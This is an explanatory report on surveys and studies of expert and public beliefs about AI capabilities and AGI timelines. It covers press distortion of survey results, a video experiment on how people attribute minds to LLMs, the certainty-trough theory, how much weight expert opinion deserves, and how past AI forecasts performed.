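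The public panel is weighted to match the US population, but it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so a typical American might answer differently. The institute's summary gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters. If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Neither these dates nor the task forecasts show whether anyone expects an LLM to reach AGI.

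### Present ability, future ability and desirability

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts for Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The experts had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, some of which were about business, policy or ethics, so not all of the experts build models.

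| What people judged | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Present ability** | | |
| Today's AI would drive people around better than professional drivers | 19% | 51% |
| Today's AI would write songs better than professionals | 14% | 16% |
| **Effects on jobs over 20 years** | | |
| Fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |
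| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| **Desirability** | | |
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |

On present ability, experts rated AI higher or about the same. The public's highest figure for any task was 26%, for medical diagnosis.

The answers about jobs are mixed, and they are poor evidence of what people think AI will be able to do, because an expert could expect AI to teach mathematics well and still expect schools to keep hiring teachers. The figures for truck drivers are easier to interpret, because experts were far more likely than non-experts both to think that AI already drives well and to expect it to replace drivers.

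Independent thought is the clearest case where the public expects more of AI than experts do. Among US adults, 40% considered it extremely or very likely that AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts called this unlikely. But "think on its own" is vague. A researcher may take it to mean being conscious, and a nurse may take it to mean acting without waiting for instructions. In the second sense, an agent that works through a long programming task without supervision arguably thinks on its own already.

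A 2025 Elon University poll found that 49% of Americans who use LLMs considered the models smarter than themselves. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 29% of researchers called current LLM-based systems intelligent. The gap does not necessarily mean that users are far more impressed than experts, because the two questions set very different standards. Someone may believe that ChatGPT knows more law, chemistry and French than she does, and still not trust it to drive her anywhere. A linguistics professor might agree with her on both points but deny that ChatGPT is intelligent because it has no body.

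The poll also covered only LLM users, and people who find a product useless tend to stop using it. If half of all adults used LLMs and only 20% of non-users thought the models were smarter than themselves, about 35% of all adults would think so.

Experts and the public differ most on whether AI is desirable, which is easy to confuse with how capable they think it is. In the 2024 surveys, 35% of US adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans, compared with 20% of experts, and 17% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts. A person can think AI is dangerous because it is incompetent, for example when it gives patients wrong advice, so in many cases it would be a mistake to interpret the public's fear as a belief that AI is powerful.

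The size of the gap between experts and the public depends on who is surveyed and what answers they can choose. In the 2026 panel, 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the US to be positive, compared with 17% in the Pew survey, while the experts' figures were nearly the same in both surveys (57.5% and 56%). The public figures may differ partly because the panel's members were unusually engaged, and partly because of the options Pew offered, since 33% of its public respondents chose "equally positive and negative" and 16% were unsure.

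Experts and the public agree about some harms. In the panel, 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 US adults a similar question in June 2025, about half gave the same answer.

### Creativity and consciousness

Surveys about jobs and driving reveal little about whether people think a machine could ever have abilities they regard as distinctively human. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners (academics and industry professionals) and 212 members of the public about this in 2025. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (the firmest "no") to 5.

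| Question | Practitioners' average | Public's average |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of being creative? | 2.53 | 1.50 |
| Is AI capable of generating art? | 2.49 | 1.61 |
| Is AI capable of thinking and being conscious? | 2.22 | 1.44 |
| Will an AI system ever need protections similar to human rights? | 2.29 | 1.75 |

Practitioners and the public both leaned towards "no" on every question, but the public leaned much further. The difference was largest for creativity, where 74% of the public chose the firmest "no", compared with 32% of practitioners. A randomly chosen practitioner would rate AI higher for creativity than a randomly chosen member of the public about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. For consciousness, the figure is about 65%.

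This can be consistent with the Pew finding that the public is readier to expect independent thought. Pew asked about the next 20 years, while Loakman and Lin asked what AI "is capable of", which most people probably took to mean today's AI. The same person could answer "very likely" to Pew and "definitely not" to Loakman and Lin.

The samples also differ. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. Both the public and the practitioners were more pessimistic than Pew's groups. Only 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners expected AI's long-term effect on society to be good.

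None of the four questions measures whether people think AI can match human performance. Some respondents may believe that art requires an intention to express something, so they wouldn't call a machine's paintings art even if nobody could tell them from a human's. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners are more likely to use a less demanding definition of creativity, which only requires producing new ideas. If so, part of the gap comes from defining words differently, much like the dispute among researchers over whether LLMs are intelligent.

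### One survey result in the news

Few people read surveys of AI researchers, but many see headlines about them, which can change the findings substantially. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling alone would be enough to reach AGI. Live Science's headline called current models a "dead end" and added that "scientists agree", while another headline reduced the result to "AGI unrealistic".

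| Wording | What it rules out | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI | Probably, the scaling-alone claim | Developers will need something more |
| Current models are a "dead end" | Any large role for today's models | Developers should start again with something else |
| "AGI unrealistic" | AGI by any method | Nobody is going to build it |

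The "dead end" headline leaves out the words about scaling, and "AGI unrealistic" leaves out the method altogether. The second headline also contradicts other surveys of the same profession, in which researchers estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point in the 2040s.

Marta, the hypothetical translation researcher, sees a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and only 5 of those 50 percentage points come from scaling alone. If AAAI's result convinced her that scaling alone could never work, which is more than most respondents claimed, she would drop those 5 points and rescale the rest, so her estimate would fall to 45/95, or about 47%. A reader who knew only the headline "AGI unrealistic" might go from 50% to 5%.

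Live Science had room for an accurate headline, since "Most surveyed researchers doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI" is shorter than the one it ran. Journalists also err on the optimistic side, as they did in September 2026 with a mismatched comparison of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score and an older model's. Someone who followed both stories would have read that LLMs were finished and, about a year and a half later, that one of them had gained 92 points on a test of intelligence.

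Experiments on other subjects suggest that such headlines can affect readers. In 2014, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that a misleading headline could affect what people remembered and inferred from an accurate article. Reports that scientists agree may also influence beliefs. In a 2015 study, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. Participants raised their estimates of the consensus, and their own beliefs moved slightly in the same direction. AAAI's 76% falls well short of that consensus and concerns a forecast. These studies cannot show how many readers the headlines about AGI persuaded.

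### What a five-minute video can change

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested how messages affect beliefs about LLMs in particular. In November 2024, the researchers recruited 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video of under five minutes, and the fourth watched no video.

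The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. In the remaining part, one video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

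| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. It did not change the physiological ratings, so people did not simply give higher numbers to everything. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, which means that viewers drew their own conclusions from the video as a whole. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these ratings.

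People who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in LLMs but trusted their answers less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). Watching any of the three videos also made people more confident in their ratings, even though the videos gave very different impressions of what an LLM is.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had seen it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared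 with 62% across all groups.

Using the system weakened the companion video's message. Among people who had watched the video, those who had already worked with Theta's responses rated LLMs' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet done so. This was one of several exploratory comparisons, and Theta was unusually unreliable, so a reliable chatbot might have had the opposite effect. Still, the result suggests that an impression from a video may not last long once people try the product.

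Average ratings of cognitive capacities also fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in the nine months between the two experiments, even though the models improved a great deal in that time. Chen and colleagues think growing familiarity may be the reason. They also changed how they selected participants, from self-reported knowledge of AI to frequency of LLM use, which could account for some of the fall.

The experiment has limits as evidence about the press, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Participants saw one message, made for the study, and gave their ratings immediately, whereas news readers see hundreds of conflicting messages from sources they trust to different degrees. The ratings also concern what LLMs are like today, so they don't show what participants expect LLMs to be able to do in the future. Someone who thinks of LLMs as mere machines may still expect them to do a surgeon's job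 one day.

### Whether reading changes experts' minds

Experts might be harder to persuade, because they already know many of the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 to 5, read one of four randomly assigned short texts, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI.

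After reading, people were slightly more worried about catastrophic risks, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the three warnings had no more effect than the WIRED article. Most of the statements concerned risk, not whether LLMs can reach human level, and a researcher can expect LLMs to reach that level and still consider them safe.

One of the nine statements does come close to the dispute over LLMs. Before reading, 27% of respondents agreed that "existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI", but the paper gives no figure for after the reading. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In their comments, some respondents objected that a text they had read extrapolated naively from past trends, a common complaint about the case for scaling.

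The study could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, and answers as varied as those on existing paradigms, comparing the groups would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing people with their own earlier answers lowers that threshold, to about 0.6 points if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8. The companion video's effect on cognitive ratings was about 0.35 points when converted to a five-point scale. Field's result therefore rules out large shifts in opinion, but the study would probably have missed an effect as large as the video's.

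### Distance and certainty

Sociologists of science have a more general theory that a result seems more certain to people far from the research than to the scientists who produced it. Harry Collins, who spent years studying physicists searching for gravitational waves, described this with the phrase "distance lends enchantment". People in the laboratory know how much judgement, luck and repair work went into a result, but textbooks and newspapers leave out those details.

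Donald MacKenzie revised this picture in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who built the systems had many doubts about their accuracy, while officials who were committed to the missiles but did not build them had few. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme or preferred another weapon, such as bombers, also had many doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because the committed officials are at the bottom of a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work.

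For LLMs, the builders would be research engineers. Executives, investors and enthusiastic users would be at the bottom of the trough, and people who reject the technology or back a rival would be on the far side. LeCun is hard to place because he knows neural networks as well as anyone but is committed to an alternative.

A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, a team led from University College London (UCL), is a weak test of these ideas. In it, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. If insiders were full of doubt, one would expect fewer than half to agree with such a strong claim.

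But everyone in the survey had recently published an AI paper, which is a loose definition of an insider. A radiologist who uses a purchased model to sort scans can publish such a paper without having trained a large model. She would belong with the committed users, whom MacKenzie's theory predicts to be certain. The 51% could fit the certainty trough if most respondents were users like her, and count against it if most were builders. Agreement is also a poor measure of certainty, because someone who strongly disagrees may be just as certain. A proper test would put the same question to engineers, executives, ordinary users and people who avoid AI, and ask each for a range of probabilities.

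Other surveys give mixed evidence. In Field's sample, AI safety researchers agreed most strongly that existing methods can produce AGI, with an average of 3.57, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with machine learning techniques, which seems to fit the idea that people slightly removed from the technology are more impressed by it. However, all the averages for this group are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that it contained only seven people. People who already expect current methods to lead to AGI also have more reason to go into safety research.

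The general public doesn't fit Collins's version well. McClain and colleagues found that 33% of US adults were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts, and that the public was also more often unsure about most other topics. MacKenzie's curve allows for doubt among people far from the research, but he explained it by distrust or by commitment to something else. Distrust of companies was similar in the two groups, with 59% of the public and 55% of experts having little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly. Many people may be unsure because they haven't thought much about AI.

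### How to measure the effect of the press

None of these studies examines how the press coverage people see relates to whether they believe LLMs can reach human-level AI. Chen and colleagues used specially made videos and asked about mental capacities. Field used one press article, as a comparison text, and asked mainly about risk. The polls of the public measured opinions but not their causes.

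The 2026 panel is weak evidence that press coverage changes people's opinions slowly. Between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, a period full of AI news, the public's average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by only 0.07 levels, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. But the institute did not record what anyone had read, and the public's average could have barely changed because enthusiastic and sceptical stories pushed different people in opposite directions.

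A survey that only asked people how much AI news they read would not show whether press coverage affects their opinions of LLMs. If heavy readers had more faith in LLMs, the articles might have persuaded them, or they might read the articles because they were already excited. They might also use LLMs at work, which could cause both the reading and the faith.

An experiment based on AAAI's result would avoid this problem. Researchers would show every participant the same accurate article about the survey, but chance would decide which headline stood above it: an accurate one, "dead end" or "AGI unrealistic". A fourth group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then give percentages for the following:

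1. the chance of human-level AI by 2047, with a definition;
2. the chance that scaling alone would be enough, if human-level AI arrives;
3. the chance that LLMs with more training, memory and tools would be enough, again if it arrives;
4. the share of AI researchers who, in the participant's opinion, doubt scaling.

The last question would show whether a headline works by changing what people think experts believe. If "AGI unrealistic" lowered the first number and the accurate headline lowered only the second, the distortion would have had a measurable cost. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

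n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how widely they vary, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If σ is 28 percentage points and d is 5, n is about 490, so four groups would need about 2,000 people. The researchers should ask the same questions again a month later, because an effect that disappears by the weekend would hardly matter for public opinion.

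Testing the effect of months of reading is harder. Researchers could pay a random half of another sample to follow AI news for three months, record what both halves read, and compare their answers at the end. They should also include some AI researchers, who also read the news and mostly work on one small part of the field. A specialist in speech recognition may learn what her colleagues think of LLMs mainly from headlines about what "scientists agree" on.

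## How much weight expert opinion deserves

Most AI researchers who have answered the question doubt that scaling alone will be enough for human-level AI, and people often take this as evidence that it won't be. That inference depends on four premises: the people who answered represent the experts, they are experts in this particular question, their judgments are reasonably independent, and experts have a good record on similar questions. None of these has to hold perfectly, but AAAI's 76% is weaker evidence if any of them fails.

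### Who answers

An older survey shows how much the mix of respondents can matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year there would be a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
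| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, and the overall median was the same as theirs. The other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later.

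The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, they picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Only three did, and two of them expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median and one later. We can infer almost nothing about the other 25 from so few replies.

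Even a survey that every researcher answered could be biased, because people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that this makes the median predicted date around two decades earlier. Career choice may bias opinions about scaling in the opposite direction, because many senior researchers joined the field to work on other methods. Researchers as a group could therefore expect human-level AI too early and underestimate the part LLMs will play in it.

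The 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues had a 15% response rate, and only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The small share is reassuring about bias, because it means enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the sample. But it also means that more than nine in ten respondents gave opinions on a question they had not studied closely.

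### Understanding a system and forecasting its successors

Being able to explain every operation in a transformer does not let an engineer predict what a model with a hundred times as much training will be able to do. In the same way, a paediatrician knows how bones grow but uses a growth chart to predict a child's adult height. The engineer's knowledge helps her notice bad arguments, such as the claim that a model looks up its answers in a stored copy of the internet, but it helps much less with the question that AAAI asked.

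*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises research on when experts judge well. They do better when the task repeats, when the problem can be split into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. No machine has yet reached human level, so nobody has had practice at predicting when one will. AI researchers do get quick feedback on smaller questions, such as whether a new training method will raise a test score, which is a good reason to trust them more about the next model than about AGI.

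Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress through "grind", meaning lots of work and money, from progress through insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but usually not by decades. Insight is much harder to forecast, because nobody knows what the missing idea is or who is close to it.

Forecasters who extrapolate computing power to a date for human-level AI rely on the claim that scaling alone is enough, without new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala found that these forecasters often gave no argument for that claim. Sceptics may be right that an idea is missing and still have no way of knowing whether someone will find it next year or in 2070.

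### What laboratory staff know

People who work at the leading AI companies see unreleased models, and they know which training runs failed and how much computing power their employer has ordered. They can also see how much of their research is done by AI. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant early sign of rapid progress and think the companies are best placed to track it.

Inside knowledge of unreleased systems is most useful for short-term forecasts. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, someone who uses a system six months before its release sees a horizon about 2.8 times as long as that of the best public system. That helps a lot in forecasting the coming year, but little in judging whether the curve will flatten in 2030, because people inside the companies have no data from that period either.

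Even people who work closely with the measurements can be surprised. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a researcher at METR wrote that her software engineering forecasts for 2026, published on 14 January, already felt "much too conservative" about a month later.

Company leaders and outside experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI laboratories have warned about. So a reader who wants to defer to the experts first has to decide which ones. If the leaders' private information explains the gap, outsiders should move toward the leaders' view as the models are released. If the leaders are more optimistic by temperament, or have more to gain from sounding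 optimistic, the gap could last for years.

### People with something to gain

Company leaders gain from optimism about large language models, and founders of rival companies, such as Yann LeCun, gain from doubt. Academics may gain from doubt too. A professor who can't afford a large training run has more to offer a field that needs new ideas than one that only needs more chips, and she has to explain in her grant applications what current methods lack.

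A speaker's motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but does not refute it. The weight the claim deserves as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a chief executive would predict AGI within five years if it were coming by then, and a 90% chance that he would predict it if it were not. Someone who thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in that time should raise their estimate to about 51% after hearing him. His prediction is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to go below 50%.

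Statements against the speaker's interest can be much more informative. Suppose the same chief executive would be 10% likely to admit that his company's method had stopped improving if it had, and 2% likely if it hadn't. His admission should raise a listener's confidence that the method had stopped improving from 50% to 83%. Sam Altman's 2023 remark that the field needed another breakthrough was closer to this kind of statement, as was François Chollet's acceptance that an LLM-based system had made meaningful progress on a test he designed.

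Motives matter less when outsiders can check the claim. OpenAI had a product to sell when it announced GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize had measured them. Readers have only Anthropic's word for how much of its research Claude does. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

They also treat investment in AI as a useful signal, because investors lose money if they are wrong. This argument is stronger when applied to people who risk their own money than to those who raise other people's, because a founder can collect a salary for ten years before their forecast proves wrong.

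### How many independent opinions a survey contains

If 475 researchers all learned to doubt scaling from the same three talks, their answers would contain little more information than the talks did. A standard formula shows how quickly this kind of overlap reduces the value of a survey. Suppose that n people each make an estimate, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of c. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

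n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Averaging people's opinions cancels out the mistakes that differ from person to person, but not the ones everyone shares. If the errors of 475 people have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is about as accurate as the average of 10 independent opinions (475/48.4).

| Correlation between errors | 475 respondents are worth | 4,260 respondents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 4,260 |
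| 0.01 | 83 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, even a survey of a million people is worth no more than 10 independent opinions. Choosing people who are less alike helps more than adding respondents. Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.02 are worth about 14 independent opinions, which is more than the 475 are worth.

Nobody has measured this correlation between experts' errors for the question about scaling. Measuring it would require many forecasts with known outcomes. Agreement alone is not enough, since experts may agree because the evidence is clear rather than because they share an error. But AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so a correlation of 0.1 is not an extreme guess.

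The value of ten independent opinions depends on how often each expert is right. A 76% majority among ten people is 7.6 to 2.4, a margin of 5.2. Suppose a reader starts with no view, at 50%, and treats each answer as a yes or no.

- If each expert has a 60% chance of being right, the reader should become about 89% confident that scaling alone will not be enough.
- If each has a 55% chance, the figure is about 74%.
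- If they do no better than a coin, it stays at 50%.

If the 475 opinions were fully independent and each had even a 51% chance of being right, the conclusion would be practically certain. This calculation is crude, because "unlikely" is not a plain no, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the experts' track record.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range. The predictions were often fifty years apart, so many must be badly wrong. About a third (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing.

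The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this finding was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions.

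| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups now look quite different. This difference does not show that the experts were more accurate. AGI researchers resembled futurists more than they resembled other AI researchers, which could mean that shared enthusiasm matters more than shared knowledge.

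Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If predictions had been spread evenly over the 60 years around that date, about 17% would have done so, so there is little sign of the effect.

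Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, all because the date had passed without human-level AI. This is weaker evidence that experts are too optimistic than it seems, because predictions can't fail in any other way until human-level AI exists. Someone who said in 1970 that it would take 200 years, for example, can't be proved too pessimistic before then. AI Impacts points out that bold early dates are also more likely to be published and remembered.

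Polls give a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought than the famous failed predictions do, and most researchers in two such polls were much more cautious. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of the answers that Müller and Bostrom reproduce, about 70% put adult human-level AI 50 or more years away. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 81% of 123 people said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

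### Forecasts that can already be graded

Forecasts about particular tests and events are a fairer record, because they can be too low as well as too high. The table lists four that were too low and four that were too high.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Too low** | | |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
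| Best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| **Too high** | | |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, at the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
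| Pace of AI progress in 2025, compared with the scenario *AI 2027* | 100% | About 65% |
| AI replaces scientists and other "thinking professions" (a prediction from 2011) | Within a decade | It had not by 2021 |

The median expert surveyed in late 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* did not expect AI to score 33% until the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.2 was solving an earlier set of problems and later sets may be harder, although the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. There were also only 15 problems, according to a note under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% corresponds to two. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%.

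People who follow AI very closely made some of the forecasts that overestimated progress. *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and then improving rapidly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found progress at 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's three years would take about four and a half. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to judge. Grace and colleagues found that surveyed researchers had also pushed dates back, giving later forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks in recent surveys than in the 2016 one.

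The figures for Cybench, SWE-bench, revenue and public concern come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which grades forecasts by 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for two other tests, in mathematics and machine learning research, were almost exactly right. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so we can't use people's accuracy on next year's test scores to decide whose view of human-level AI to trust.

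The Olympiad forecast comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* evaluates the results. On four AI questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But experts were less accurate than superforecasters on a climate technology question. They had expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did in both fields, so optimism about their own field would explain both results, whereas better knowledge would explain only the AI result.

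Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, so people's errors were at least partly independent. But individuals did no better than a simple program that extended the existing trend. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also concluded that models predict better than expert judgement does. For LLMs, such a model might extend METR's time horizons, but it would assume that the trend continues, which sceptics dispute.

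None of these forecasts concerns which method will lead to human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom came closest to recording predictions about that when they also asked which approaches might contribute most, letting people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience with 42% each, artificial neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%.

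Much of the progress since then has come from combining neural networks, hardware and data, none of which a majority chose. The answers can't be checked until human-level AI exists, and it may still need something else, such as the "currently completely unknown" methods that 33% also chose. But in 2013 most of these experts did not identify the approach that would dominate the next decade, and AAAI's 2025 question required a similar judgment.
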